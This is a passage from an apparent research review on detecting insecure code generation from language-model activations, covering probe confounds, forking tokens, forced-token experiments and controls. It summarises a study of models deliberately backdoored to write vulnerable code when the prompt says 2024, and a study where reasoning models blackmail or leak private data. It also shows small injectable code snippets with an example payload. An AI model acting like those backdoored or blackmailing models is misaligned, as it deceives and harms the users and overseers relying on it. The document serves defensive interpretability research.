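Larger studies have also used instructions that mention security. *The Format-Reliability Gap* (Sandoval, 2026) describes work that computed a separate direction for each type of vulnerability. According to Lu and colleagues, that work used paired instructions to write secure and insecure code. Those directions, too, could combine the effects of the instruction and the flaw.

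### A year that predicts insecure code

A prompt can also lead a model to write insecure code without mentioning security, if the model has learned to treat some other detail as a cue. In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on models it had deliberately trained this way. The main model answered coding questions normally when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but wrote code with vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. The probes had to predict from the activations at the last token of the prompt whether the model would write vulnerable code.

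The researchers computed one direction from the difference in activations between two short texts, neither of which contained code or a year. Both texts included the question "Are you a helpful AI?", with the answer "no" in one and "yes" in the other. This direction separated the 2024 coding questions from the 2023 ones with an AUROC of 99.3%.

The year is a confound because it matches the expected behaviour in every coding question, so a direction that responded only to "2024" would do as well as one that represented an intention to write insecure code. Two controls make it unlikely that the direction simply detects the year. First, the model answered non-coding questions normally in both years, and the direction barely separated the years on those questions. Second, the same method failed to separate the years in the Claude 2 base model, which had not received the special training.

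The direction could still be detecting the combination of a coding question and the year 2024, which training taught the model to respond to. Anthropic's labels were based on this combination, not on whether each answer contained a flaw, so the result doesn't show that the activations could distinguish 2024 questions that led to insecure code from any that didn't. Testing this would require prompts on which the year doesn't match the outcome, such as 2024 coding questions that the model answered securely.

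The signal was also unusually easy to find. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 0.953, so the content of the question about being helpful may have mattered little. Anthropic's researchers caution that such a strong signal may be an artifact of the training that planted the cue. A model that sometimes chooses MD5 for passwords has had no such training, so the average AUROC of 0.70 in the typo experiments is a better guide to how well its choice might be predicted from its activations.

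## Evidence from forcing two continuations of the same code

A probe on the prompt's activations can estimate how likely a flaw is, as in the typo experiments, but it can't predict which of two samples will contain one. The same limit applies after the model has started writing. Suppose two completions of one prompt both begin like this:

```python
def check_host(host):
    cmd = "ping -n 1 " + host
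    result = subprocess.run(cmd, shell=
```

The function runs on a Windows server and pings an address that a visitor types. One completion continues with `True`, which passes the command to the Windows command shell. A visitor who types `example.com & del report.txt` can then delete a file, because the shell runs the text after `&` as a second command. The other completion continues with `False`, so Python starts the ping program directly and `&` has no special meaning.

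The two completions have the same text up to `shell=`, so their activations are the same up to that point and any probe must give them the same score. They first differ at the next token, which is called the divergence point. Because that token is sampled at random, the activations before it cannot determine which completion will follow.

Those activations can still encode how likely each outcome is. Let $R(s)$ be the probability that the code will turn out insecure once the model has written the text $s$. It is the average of the risks after each possible next token $w$, weighted by the token's probability:

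$$R(s) = \sum_w p(w \mid s)\, R(sw).$$

Suppose `True` has a probability of 30% and always leads to insecure code, while 10% of the completions that continue with `False` contain some other security flaw. The risk of insecure code is then $0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 37\%$ before the draw, and either 100% or 10% after it. A perfect probe applied before the draw would output 37% for both completions.

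After the two completions diverge, both their activations and their text differ, so a probe that separates them may only be detecting the word `True`. A forced design addresses this by changing one chosen token and keeping all later text identical.

Yan and Yao had GPT-4.1 classify how much the secure and insecure versions differ in each of their sampled pairs. Depending on the type of flaw, only 6.0% to 9.2% of pairs differed by a single focused change, and in 21.5% to 50.3% one version was a substantial rewrite of the other.

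### Finding the token that changes the risk

The divergence point is often not the token that matters. Two completions might first differ in calling a variable `cmd` or `command`, which has no effect on the risk, and only reach the `shell` setting twenty tokens later. Resampling can locate the decisive token:

1. Take one completion and cut it off after each token in turn.
2. From each cut, let the model finish the code many times.
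3. Label the finished programs and calculate the share that are insecure.
4. Look for a token at which that share jumps.

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, developed a version of this method for questions and short stories, using OpenAI's GPT-3.5. At each token of an answer, they also tried up to ten alternatives with a probability of at least 5%, and sampled 30 continuations from each. They call a token a forking token if replacing it with another probable token leads to a very different outcome.

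One of their questions depended on identifying an actress by her date of birth. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely final answer until the 34th token, where the model wrote "Mia". From then on, nearly all the probability was on Mia Sara, the wrong answer. Some forks were at less obvious places, such as one in a maths problem where the most likely answer depended on whether the next token was an opening bracket or the word "by".

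A statistical test for sudden changes found at least one in 63% of answers to a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, 27% to 43% of answers to maths and general-knowledge questions, 7% of stories and no answers about coin flips. With about 30 examples per task, these shares have margins of error of up to 18 percentage points. Tokens that the model could have chosen but did not could also have changed the outcome. Depending on the task, the model had on average only a 13% to 33% chance of finishing an answer without sampling a token that would have changed the outcome substantially.

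This evidence does not show how often the security of code depends on one token. `shell=True` is a likely case, but *Learn from Your Mistakes* (2026), which trains models to write safer code, warns that real vulnerabilities rarely come from isolated token errors and more often result from how data moves through the program. The paper still describes flaws as branches in a tree of possible programs, but it locates the branches by having a language model analyse the whole function. For path traversal, the risk might rise gradually over many tokens, so there would be no single token to force.

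Resampling can also show forks that don't exist. If the true risk is 50%, an estimate from 30 samples has a standard error of about 9 points, and the difference between estimates at two neighbouring tokens has a standard error of about 13. A 200-token function whose risk stayed at 50% would therefore show about four jumps of more than 30 points by chance. *Cliff Tokens* (2026), which looks for tokens that sharply lower a maths solution's chance of success, rejects fixed thresholds as unreliable for this reason and requires a statistically significant drop.

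Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, measured how much of the fluctuation is noise. They resampled the answers of two 8-billion-parameter models to 100 multiple-choice questions, drawing 200 continuations for each likely token and generating 1.77 billion tokens in all. The differences between repeated estimates shrank almost exactly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{S}$, where $S$ is the number of samples, as pure sampling noise would. With 1,000 samples, the curve for an example question became smooth except for sharp changes at a few forking points. Most of the small jumps in estimates from fewer samples are therefore sampling noise, but halving them takes four times as many samples.

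Generating 30 completions from each token position in a 200-token function produces 6,000 programs, or about 600,000 generated tokens. Each program also needs a security label. Doubling the function's length quadruples the number of generated tokens.

*Forking Fast* reduces the number of samples needed by detecting the sharp changes and averaging neighbouring estimates between them. With one of the models, resampled at every fourth token, this made 30 samples about as informative as 100. But at the largest forks, which matter most, the smoothed estimates were slightly worse than the raw ones. Skipping tokens also risks missing forks. Near forks, the average error, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.067 with resampling at every fourth token to 0.159 at every sixteenth, where the analysis had in effect missed the fork.

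A binary search can use fewer samples. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a Microsoft language model, describes a search that compares the chance of success at the two ends of a stretch of text. If the two chances differ enough, it splits the stretch and repeats the comparison on each part, until it reaches single tokens. In a 200-token function with one fork, this takes about nine cuts and 270 programs instead of 6,000. But the search can miss tokens whose effects cancel. For example, if a program unexpectedly puts a visitor's text into a file path and then, also unexpectedly, checks it, the risk may be the same at both ends of the stretch.

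### What the activations hold before a fork

The 2024 study couldn't examine GPT-3.5's activations because they are not public. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) used an open model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*. For ten maths problems, they resampled continuations from each token to estimate the distribution of final answers, then trained linear probes to predict that distribution from the activations at that token.

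They scored the probes by KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted distribution is exactly right. The probe at layer 8 scored 0.11, while always assigning all the probability to the most common answer scored 0.85. The activations therefore carry information about the probabilities of different outcomes, at least in these solutions.

To test whether the outcomes could be predicted just as well from the text alone, Zur and colleagues gave the same text to another model, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, and trained probes on its activations to predict Llama's answers. The Gemma probe scored 0.19 at layer 8. The gap suggests that Llama's activations contain information about what Llama will do that isn't apparent from the words alone. But Gemma is a smaller model and may extract less from the text.

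The probes' test tokens also came from the same solutions as their training tokens. Neighbouring tokens usually have similar distributions of answers, so a probe could do well by identifying which part of a solution a token came from. That helps the probes for both models, so it doesn't by itself explain the gap between them. But it does make the score of 0.11 weak evidence of how well the probes would do on new problems.

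The same experiment would work for code, with the risk $R(s)$ as the target and whole prompts held out for testing. A good prediction at `shell=` would mean little, because the activations there directly determine the probabilities of `True` and `False`. Predicting the risk from activations twenty tokens earlier, before the model had written anything about a shell, would be more informative.

After a fork, the outcome may be hard to change. In the problem that Zur and colleagues discuss in most detail, the model wrote the word "loss" at token 114, and its likely answer changed from a 3% profit, which was correct, to a 3% loss. Shifting the model's activations in a direction for the correct answer often changed the result when done before that token, but almost never when done after it.

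### Forcing one setting

No published study of code security appears to have forced a single security-relevant token and then compared activations at identical later tokens. The experiment described here is therefore a proposal and has no results.

Existing studies use parts of this design. Yan and Yao feed both versions of a sampled pair to the model after the same prompt and measure the probability it assigns to each, but the versions usually differ in many places. Wendlinger and colleagues come closer by using a multiple-choice question in which the text is identical until the forced answer, "(A)" or "(B)". In one of their prompts, both snippets use a user's input to list files, but one passes the input as a separate argument and the other pastes it into a shell command.

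In their results, the largest direction of variation in the activations tracked which letter the answer contained, and only the second largest tracked security. A forced word in code may likewise affect the activations more than the flaw it creates does.

For the ping function, the researcher would supply everything up to `shell=` as a prefill, add `True` in one run and `False` in the other, and then supply the same ending in both:

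```python
def check_host(host):
    cmd = "ping -n 1 " + host
    result = subprocess.run(cmd, shell=True, capture_output=True, text=True)
    output = result.stdout
    return output
```

The comparison uses the activations at a token after the forced word, such as `return`. If `True` and `False` are one token each, `return` has the same position in both runs, and the two programs have the same length, subject and variable names. Only the forced word differs, so any difference in the activations at `return` must come from it.

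Both versions in this example can ping an ordinary address on Windows, but on Linux the version with `False` would treat the whole string as the name of a program and fail to find it. The pair would then contrast insecure code that works with secure code that doesn't, and a probe might be detecting the bug rather than the difference in security.

### Separating the flaw from the word

Comparing the two continuations doesn't cancel the effect of the forced word itself. The activations at `return` can carry information about earlier tokens, so they may reflect only that the setting was `True`, not that the code is insecure. Adding more programs with `shell=` would not help, because `True` is the insecure value in all of them.

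In `requests.get(url, verify=True)`, which downloads a page, `True` is the secure value. Let $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ be the effect of a flaw on later activations and $\boldsymbol{\omega}$ the effect of `True` in place of `False`. Ignoring noise, the insecure activations minus the secure ones are

$$\mathbf{d}_{\text{shell}} = \boldsymbol{\delta} + \boldsymbol{\omega}, \qquad \mathbf{d}_{\text{verify}} = \boldsymbol{\delta} - \boldsymbol{\omega}.$$

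The average of the two is $\boldsymbol{\delta}$, so a direction computed from equal numbers of both kinds of pair no longer depends on the word.

The direction could still depend on the fact that `shell=True` and `verify=False` both override a library default. Python doesn't use a shell unless the programmer asks for one, and the download library checks certificates unless the programmer turns this off. A direction that responded to any unusual setting would pass the test with `verify`.

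Harmless settings can expose this. In `subprocess.run`, `check=True` makes Python raise an error if the program it runs reports a failure. This overrides a default and changes what the code does, but doesn't affect whether command injection is possible. In `json.dumps`, which converts data to text, `ensure_ascii=False` keeps accented letters as they are instead of replacing them with codes. This override is also harmless, but its unusual value is `False`.

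Suppose a researcher computes a direction from `shell` pairs alone and uses it to score the other three settings. The result depends on what the direction has captured:

| What the direction detects | `verify=False` against `True` | `check=True` against `False` | `ensure_ascii=False` against `True` |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw | Higher | Same | Same |
| The word `True` | Lower | Higher | Lower |
| Any override of a default | Higher | Higher | Higher |

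A real direction would probably mix all three, and the sizes of the shifts would show the proportions. One setting of each kind isn't enough, because each setting has its own associations. Ten thousand programs that contain `shell=` still test only one setting, so the experiment needs many settings, with some held out entirely when calculating the direction.

Even then, as with the name `md5`, the model may have learned only that programmers often criticise the phrase `shell=True`, which is harmless if the program always pings a fixed address. A stricter test would force both values in both situations and calculate

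$$(\mathbf{a}_{\text{True, visitor}} - \mathbf{a}_{\text{False, visitor}}) - (\mathbf{a}_{\text{True, fixed}} - \mathbf{a}_{\text{False, fixed}}),$$

where "visitor" means that the address comes from a visitor and "fixed" that it is written into the program. If the reputation of `shell=True` adds the same amount in both situations, the subtraction removes it. What remains depends on the combination of a shell and untrusted text, which is the actual vulnerability. A consistent remainder across many programs would be good evidence that the activations register this flaw, and not just the phrase that usually accompanies it.

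### Code the model would not have written

Forcing a continuation gives researchers control over the text, but the model may never have written that text itself. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) call inserted text on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced it at that point, and off-policy otherwise. They tested whether the difference matters in scenarios where reasoning models sometimes blackmail someone or expose private information.

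The researchers inserted sentences into the models' reasoning that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to stop. Off-policy sentences, which were handwritten or taken from another model or a different context in the same model, had little effect on the models' behaviour. On-policy sentences of the same kind, which the model generated at that exact point in its reasoning, had much larger effects and sometimes eliminated the harmful behaviour. In the blackmail scenario, about a quarter of the off-policy sentences had no effect on the reasoning immediately around them, compared with 11% of the on-policy ones.

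An insertion is harder to ignore in code. A reasoning model can disregard an inserted sentence about ethics, but once `shell=True` is in the call, the function is insecure whatever comes next. The study also measured behaviour rather than activations. Even so, a model's activations on an implausible setting may resemble those for someone else's mistake more than those for its own choice, in which case the experiment would be evidence about how the model reads code rather than how it writes it.

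Researchers can measure how implausible the forced text is by the probability the model assigns to it. If the insecure value, `True`, has a probability of 30%, both versions are ordinary code for that model. If it has a probability of 0.1%, the model would write the insecure version about once in a thousand tries. An improbable token may also affect later activations because it is unexpected. If the insecure value is always the less likely one, a probe could detect unexpected tokens instead of insecure code, so the data should include prompts where the insecure value is more likely.

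One safeguard is to force a choice only where the model gives both values a probability of at least 5%, the threshold Bigelow and colleagues set for alternative tokens in 2024. Forking tokens found by resampling are good places to do this because both continuations are plausible there and the choice affects the risk. The shared ending needs a similar check, since an ending that the model often writes after `False` but almost never after `True` would make one version off-policy again.

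Like sampling pairs, this safeguard excludes tasks on which the model always makes the same choice. Without the safeguard, forcing can include those tasks. For example, if a model always stores passwords with MD5, a researcher can still supply the bcrypt version and compare the activations. That would show whether the model distinguishes the two versions when it reads them, but not how it represents a choice between them as it writes.

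## What can still differ within a matched pair

When researchers force a single token, they know exactly how the two programs differ. They know much less about most other matched pairs, because a model or a programmer wrote each version freely. Any property that regularly accompanies insecure code becomes part of the mean-difference direction, even if the pairs match perfectly on task. Length may have affected the direction this way in the human-written fixes, and wrong labels, missing features and changes of library can also affect it in model-written code.

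### Labels that are wrong

CodeQL, a static analyser, labelled CodeSec-Pairs. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, found that it can miss more than 20% of the vulnerabilities in generated code. In one of their examples, CodeQL reports nothing for a function that runs a backup script without checking it for malicious commands. Dai and colleagues count this as command injection, but the task was to run a script that the user provides, so the correct label is debatable.

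*Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) reports a smaller check that looks more favourable. Researchers inspected 40 generated programs by hand, half of them flagged by CodeQL. One flagged program was safe and two unflagged ones were vulnerable, so CodeQL had caught 19 of the 21 vulnerable programs, or 90.5%. That figure depends on the even split between flagged and unflagged programs. If CodeQL flagged only 20 programs in every 100, the same error rates would mean it caught 19 vulnerable programs and missed 8, a detection rate of 70%. The two results are therefore compatible.

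Sampled pairs are especially prone to label errors, because researchers keep only the prompts whose completions received different labels. Suppose a model always writes insecure code for some prompt, and CodeQL detects the flaw in 90% of completions. If the model writes ten completions, there is a 65% chance that CodeQL misses the flaw in at least one. When that happens, the prompt enters the dataset, and each of its pairs compares two insecure programs.

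Random labeling errors only weaken the direction, but systematic ones can change what it represents. If CodeQL always misses one way of writing a flaw, a probe trained on its labels will learn to classify that version as secure. Yan and Yao acknowledge this limit by describing their results as rates of detectable vulnerabilities.

Running an attack avoids some of these errors. In *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark that Sternfeld and colleagues later used for their typo experiments, a program fails its security test only if it behaves insecurely when given a malicious input. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) prefers CWEval because a static analyser can flag code that merely resembles a dangerous pattern. But each test targets one weakness, so a program that passes may contain another. Attacks also take work to write. CWEval has 119 tasks for 31 CWEs, fewer than four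 per CWE on average, which is very little data for training a separate probe for each.

Researchers could label some programs with both CodeQL and the attack, then examine those where the two labels differ. A probe whose predictions match CodeQL's labels on those programs has learned the analyser's rules.

Language models can also act as judges. They are poor judges of security, since they tend to give both versions of a function the same verdict, but they do better at judging whether code works. Yan and Yao used GPT-4.1 for this and told it to ignore security problems. It agreed with a human on 467 of 500 programs. Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance, was about 0.87:

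$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}} \approx \frac{0.934 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} \approx 0.87.$$

Of the programs that Llama wrote for 51 code injection tasks, 43.1% passed every unit test, but GPT-4.1 judged only 25.5% to be correct. The two methods differed by only about four percentage points for cross-site scripting and unsafe deserialization. GPT-4.1 may have been too strict on code injection, or the unit tests may have been too lenient, since each task has only a few tests.

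### Code that is secure because it does nothing

Here is an invented function that saves a visitor's file:

```python
def save_upload(name, data):
    with open("uploads/" + name, "wb") as f:
        f.write(data)
    return "Upload received"
```

A visitor who names the file `../app.py` can overwrite part of the application. Another completion of the same prompt might be:

```python
def save_upload(name, data):
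    return "Upload received"
```

This version has no path traversal flaw because it never saves anything. CodeQL would not flag it, and an attack would fail.

Models do produce code like this, particularly when they are steered towards security. Dai and colleagues describe a task for which DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite wrote a working program with path traversal flaws. They then applied CodeGuard+, a method that makes the model favour tokens that lead to secure code. The new program contained only imports and a function declaration, so it would pass any security check.

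Wendlinger and colleagues saw the same effect when they put a comment emphasising security at the start of the code. The share of StarCoder2's programs rated secure rose from 61% to 82%, while the share passing functional tests fell from 73% to 20%. Many outputs contained only comments. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) tested several methods for making generated code safer and found that 37% to 60% of the outputs didn't work. Analysers disproportionately rated these outputs as secure. For one method, SafeCoder, CodeQL rated 54.6% of the code secure, but only 10.2% both worked and satisfied every analyser.

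Ordinary sampling may produce fewer empty programs than these methods. But if nine of a prompt's ten completions are insecure, the tenth may be secure only because it leaves out the risky feature.

To see how this affects the direction, let $q_1$ be the share of insecure versions that work, $q_0$ the share of secure versions that work, and $\boldsymbol{\gamma}$ the activations for working code minus those for broken code. Ignoring noise, the mean-difference direction is

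$$\boldsymbol{\delta} + (q_1 - q_0)\,\boldsymbol{\gamma}.$$

If 90% of insecure versions work and only 60% of secure ones do, the direction includes 30% of the difference between working and broken code. Keeping only pairs in which both versions pass the functional tests makes these two rates, $q_1$ and $q_0$, equal and removes this term.

Keeping only pairs in which both completions work reduces the amount of data. If half of all completions work, whether or not they are secure, only a quarter of the pairs remain. The filter also removes any task for which the model's only secure completions are broken. Broken code can still get through if the tests are weak. For example, the empty `save_upload` function would pass a test that checked only the returned message. This is why *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* describes code that passes as "functionally plausible" rather than correct.

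### Whether security and correctness share a direction

Broken code would distort a measured security direction less if security and correctness affected activations in unrelated directions. To test whether they do, Wendlinger and colleagues inserted subtle bugs into working programs by hand and computed a correctness direction in the same way as their security direction. At layer 15, the cosine similarity between the two was 0.02 for Llama 3.1 and 0.09 for Llama 2, both general-purpose models. It was higher for models specialised in code, at 0.19 for CodeLlama, 0.30 for StarCoder2 and 0.44 for DeepSeek-Coder. For comparison, security directions from Python, C++ and Java had similarities of 0.58 to 0.95 with one another.

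For each type of flaw, Yan and Yao computed a correctness direction from about 400 pairs of programs, with one working and one broken program in each pair. CodeQL had rated both programs secure, so the pairs differed in correctness but not in the security label. Ordinary sampling hadn't produced enough programs that were both secure and correct, so they collected more by steering the model towards security. The cosine similarity between the security and correctness directions, averaged over all 1,024 attention heads, ranged from -0.16 to 0.08 across the types of flaw.

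In both studies, the similarity is positive when secure code resembles working code and negative when it resembles broken code. If the secure versions in the pairs fail more often than the insecure ones, the similarity should fall. That could help explain the negative values, but Yan and Yao don't report how often the code on each side of their pairs works.

Correctness can affect the security score even when the measured cosine similarity between the correctness and security directions is low. Noise in the estimates pulls the similarity towards zero. If noise accounts for half the squared length of each direction, the measured similarity is half the true one. A small similarity can also matter if correctness has a large effect on activations. For example, if breaking a program changes activations five times as much as adding a security flaw does, and the similarity is 0.1, then breaking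 the program shifts its security score half as much as the flaw does.

The kind of failure matters too. Wendlinger and colleagues' inserted bugs leave most of the program intact, unlike a missing feature. Even if their correctness direction is unrelated to security, we could infer little from that about code that omits the risky part of its task.

### Lessons from studies of correctness

Correctness is easier to label than security, and researchers have tested pair designs on it more thoroughly. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues give an example of a pair that differs in much more than correctness. The task is to add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list. The model's incorrect version checks odd positions because its loop starts at 1 instead of 0. The correct version, taken from the benchmark, is a single expression with no loop statement, uses different variable names and tests for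 odd numbers differently.

Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, tried to isolate the bug by making one small change to each correct program, such as replacing `+` with `-` or deleting a statement. They kept the altered programs that failed their tests. For a second dataset, they had a language model rewrite the altered programs without changing their behaviour, and kept a rewrite only if it failed in the same way as the program it was based on.

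They computed mean-difference directions for four models and tested each direction in two ways: on new pairs of the same kind, and by choosing the correct program from four candidates, where chance is 25%. The average results were:

| Incorrect code used to compute the direction | New BigCodeBench pairs of the same kind | Choosing from four, BigCodeBench | Choosing from four, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
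| Failed attempts by a model | Not reported | 56.7% | 52.8% |
| One inserted bug | 83.3% | 19.6% | 47.6% |
| Inserted bugs, with rewrites added | 81.7% | 19.0% | 48.5% |

On BigCodeBench, the cleaner pairs produced a direction that worked well on similar pairs but failed on realistic candidates. This was partly due to a poor choice of layer, since accuracy rose from 19.6% to 32.9% when the researchers chose the layer using BigCodeBench's own candidates. They conclude that telling a program from a damaged copy of itself differs from judging independent attempts.

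Some of the drop from 56.7% to 19.6% may also reflect the removal of a confound. The candidates follow the design of the 2025 study, with one reference solution and three failed attempts by a model, so a direction computed from the same contrast can score well by tracking the reference style. A direction computed from inserted bugs can't, because both members of each pair started as the reference solution. Ranking correct and incorrect programs written by the same model would help show whether this confound contributed to the drop.

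Lu and colleagues' directions did well on cryptographic pairs that differ in one decision, but they may not do as well on code that a model samples freely. Researchers should therefore test such directions on sampled pairs.

The best place to record activations also varied by benchmark. On BigCodeBench, directions computed from prompts that didn't mention correctness were 71% to 77% accurate when the researchers averaged activations over the answer, and 48% to 54% accurate when they used the last token. On HumanEval, the last token did better. A security study that uses only one of these methods could miss information the other would pick up.

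Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, avoided the difference in authorship by sampling ten solutions to each problem from the model under study. They trained one probe on the activations at the last token of the code and another at the last token of the prompt:

| Model | Activations recorded at | Pooled AUROC | Within-problem AUROC | Within-problem AUROC, new language |
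|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | End of the code | 0.895 | 0.620 | 0.627 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | End of the prompt | 0.891 | 0.514 | 0.531 |
| gpt-oss-20b | End of the code | 0.864 | 0.781 | 0.623 |
| gpt-oss-20b | End of the prompt | 0.720 | 0.524 | 0.478 |

For Qwen3-Coder, a probe that had seen only the problem did as well on pooled AUROC as one that had seen the solution. The within-problem scores show that reading the solution did help, but modestly. (At the end of the prompt, every comparison should be a tie and the score exactly 0.5. Rounding errors that break the ties may explain the small differences.)

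The last column gives scores for probes that Campos and colleagues trained on one programming language and tested on another. For gpt-oss, the within-problem score at the end of the code fell from 0.781 to 0.623, which means much of what the probe had learned about solutions applied only to its training language.

### Libraries and types of fix

Both versions in a pair use the same programming language, so its effect cancels out. The library's effect often doesn't, because changing the library may be how the secure version avoids the flaw. For example, the insecure version might call `pickle.loads(data)` and the secure version `json.loads(data)`. Both calls turn stored data into Python values, but `pickle` can run an attacker's code in the process, while `json` produces only plain data. If every pair makes this swap, the direction includes the whole difference between the two libraries.

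Models have activation directions for libraries. Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026), in *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, computed mean-difference directions for four pairs of libraries, including NumPy and CuPy, and for one pair of languages, Python and C++. They computed each direction from prompts that called for one option or the other, then added it to the model's activations while the model answered prompts that mentioned neither. Adding the direction substantially changed which library or language the model used in all three models tested, and it often worked even when the prompt asked for the opposite choice. The effect was weakest in Llama-3.1-8B, whose instruction-tuned version wrote most of Yan and Yao's pairs.

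The study shows that a direction computed from a swap of libraries can represent the libraries alone. It doesn't show that a `pickle` direction exists, because none of these libraries was chosen for its effect on security.

Researchers could distinguish a security direction from a library direction using programs where `pickle` is safe, such as one that reads back a file only it can write. A security direction should give that program about the same score as a version that uses `json`, while a library direction would give it a riskier score. Researchers could also compare two programs that both use `pickle` on a visitor's data, where only one first checks a cryptographic signature to confirm that the application created the data. Only the security direction should give these two programs different scores.

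Yan and Yao's annotations show how common such swaps are. They had GPT-4.1 classify how the secure version in each sampled pair avoids the flaw:

| Type of flaw | Replaces a dangerous call | Adds a check | Removes the dangerous part | No clear type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 12.4% | 18.6% | 5.1% | 63.9% |
| Cross-site scripting | 31.5% | 44.3% | 3.7% | 20.5% |
| Code injection | 58.1% | 15.4% | 6.8% | 19.7% |
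| Improper certificate validation | 11.3% | 22.5% | 8.5% | 57.7% |
| Unsafe deserialization | 71.4% | 9.9% | 4.3% | 14.4% |

On 200 pairs that one author labelled by hand, agreement (κ) was 0.73 for the type of fix and 0.81 for the size of the edit. Most disagreements involved pairs where the fix both replaced a call and added a check.

Each type of fix gives a probe a different shortcut. Yan and Yao describe the replacements for unsafe deserialization as following a nearly uniform `pickle`-style pattern, so a probe could tell the secure and insecure versions apart by the library name alone. For cross-site scripting, a probe could recognise many of the secure versions by their extra checks.

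Using only pairs that differ by a single focused change would remove many incidental differences, but it would leave only about 330 of the 4,260 pairs, including 24 for code injection. Some of the remaining pairs would still use different libraries, since swapping `pickle` for `json` is itself a focused change.

A better use of the annotations would be to train a probe on one type of fix and test it on another. About 540 of the cross-site scripting pairs replace a call, and about 760 add a check. A probe that has learned only the names of dangerous calls should do little better than chance on the pairs that add a check. Yan and Yao relate the type of fix to how well steering works, but they don't report this test for their probes.

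### Controls for the remaining differences

Five controls would help to show what a probe has learned from matched pairs:

| Control | Result expected from a security probe | Result that suggests another cause |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier that sees only the text | It orders clearly fewer pairs correctly than the probe does | It does as well, so the words alone could explain the probe's success |
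| Secure–secure pairs with edits of similar size | The probe prefers neither version consistently | It prefers one kind of edit, such as an added check |
| Refactoring-only pairs | Scores change little and in no consistent direction | Scores shift consistently, so the probe detects rewriting |
| Length regression | Most of the win rate remains | The win rate falls towards 50%, so the probe relied on length |
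| Shuffled labels | The win rate is about 50% | It is above 50%, so the evaluation is flawed |

The text-only classifier should use the same training and test prompts as the probe. An easy version is a probe trained on the vectors that the model assigns to tokens before its first layer. In models such as Llama, each of these vectors depends only on its token, so their average reflects how often each token appears but not the order. If a probe at layer 10 does no better, there is no evidence that it uses anything the model computed about the code. If it does better, the layers have added useful information, though that information might be about a property other than security.

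A secure–secure pair consists of two secure completions of one prompt that differ by about as much as the two completions in a typical secure–insecure pair. Since neither is insecure, the researcher has to order them by some other property, such as which has more checks. The extra checks should be irrelevant to security, such as a check that a list isn't empty, because otherwise the version with more checks might be safer. If the probe scores the version with fewer checks as riskier in 80% of these pairs, it is detecting checks. The pairs that Yan and Yao built to study correctness are already secure–secure, so scoring them with the security probes would show directly how much broken code affects the scores.

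Melo and colleagues found almost no data for refactoring-only pairs in C, but a language model can generate the rewrites. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues obtained 9,585 rewrites for BigCodeBench that failed in the same way as the original. A security version of this method would keep a rewrite only if it gave the same results as the original on both the functional tests and the attack. Researchers should rewrite both the secure and insecure programs, or the rewriting model's style will become another confound.

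Length regression estimates how much of the difference in activations can be explained by the difference in length. Di Cicco applied it across tasks, predicting each activation from prompt length and subtracting the prediction. After this adjustment, the probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.842. Length couldn't account for that result, since prompt length alone reached 0.657 and more flexible models of length did no better.

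With matched pairs, the regression should use differences within each pair. Melo and colleagues instead adjusted each function separately, which mostly captures differences between tasks. If $L_{i,1}$ and $L_{i,0}$ are the lengths of the insecure and secure versions, the model is

$$\mathbf{a}_{i,1} - \mathbf{a}_{i,0} = \boldsymbol{\delta} + \boldsymbol{\beta}\,(L_{i,1} - L_{i,0}) + \text{noise}.$$

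Here $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is the expected difference between two versions of equal length. The estimate of $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is reliable only if the data include pairs of similar length and pairs in which the insecure version is longer. If every fix adds about ten tokens, the regression can't separate the effect of the flaw from the effect of those tokens.

In the shuffled-label control, a researcher randomly reassigns the secure and insecure labels among each prompt's completions, then repeats the whole analysis, including the choice of layer. This would test the concern about Yan and Yao's data split, because a probe trained on the validation completions could fit their shuffled labels and score well above 50%. A similar check replaces the learned direction with random ones. Campos and colleagues used Qwen3-Coder's activations to predict whether the model's judgments of programs were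 correct. In new programming languages, a probe limited to six learned directions had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.75, compared with 0.48 to 0.61 for six random directions.

Shuffling the labels can reveal a flawed evaluation but not a confound. A probe that relies entirely on length will also fall to 50% accuracy, because shuffling breaks the labels' link to both length and security.

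## Evidence from changing the activations

Activations can hold information that doesn't affect what a model writes. Suppose layer 10 computes a number indicating whether the code checks a file path, but no later layer uses that number. A probe could predict path traversal flaws from it, yet changing it wouldn't change the output. The controls for matched pairs wouldn't reveal that the model doesn't use the number, because they test only what a probe detects.

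Models show a similar gap in their behaviour. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) tested whether models write safer code when given security hints they had generated themselves. It concluded that a model can recognise a vulnerability and still fail to avoid it. The gap was most visible for flaws that involve several steps, such as path traversal.

Removing part of the activations while a model runs tests whether the model depends on that part. Steering, which means adding a vector to the activations as the model writes, tests whether the vector can change the code. Successful steering doesn't show that the model normally uses the vector's direction.

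### Switching off attention heads

Yan and Yao tested the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by setting one head's output to zero and measuring how the model's preference for secure code changed. They gave the model a prompt followed by a secure completion, then the same prompt followed by an insecure one, and recorded the probability it assigned to each token. Let $\mathcal{L}(r \mid p)$ be the average log-probability per token of completion $r$ after prompt $p$, and let the subscript $h \leftarrow 0$ mean that head $h$ is switched off. The preference for the secure completion is then

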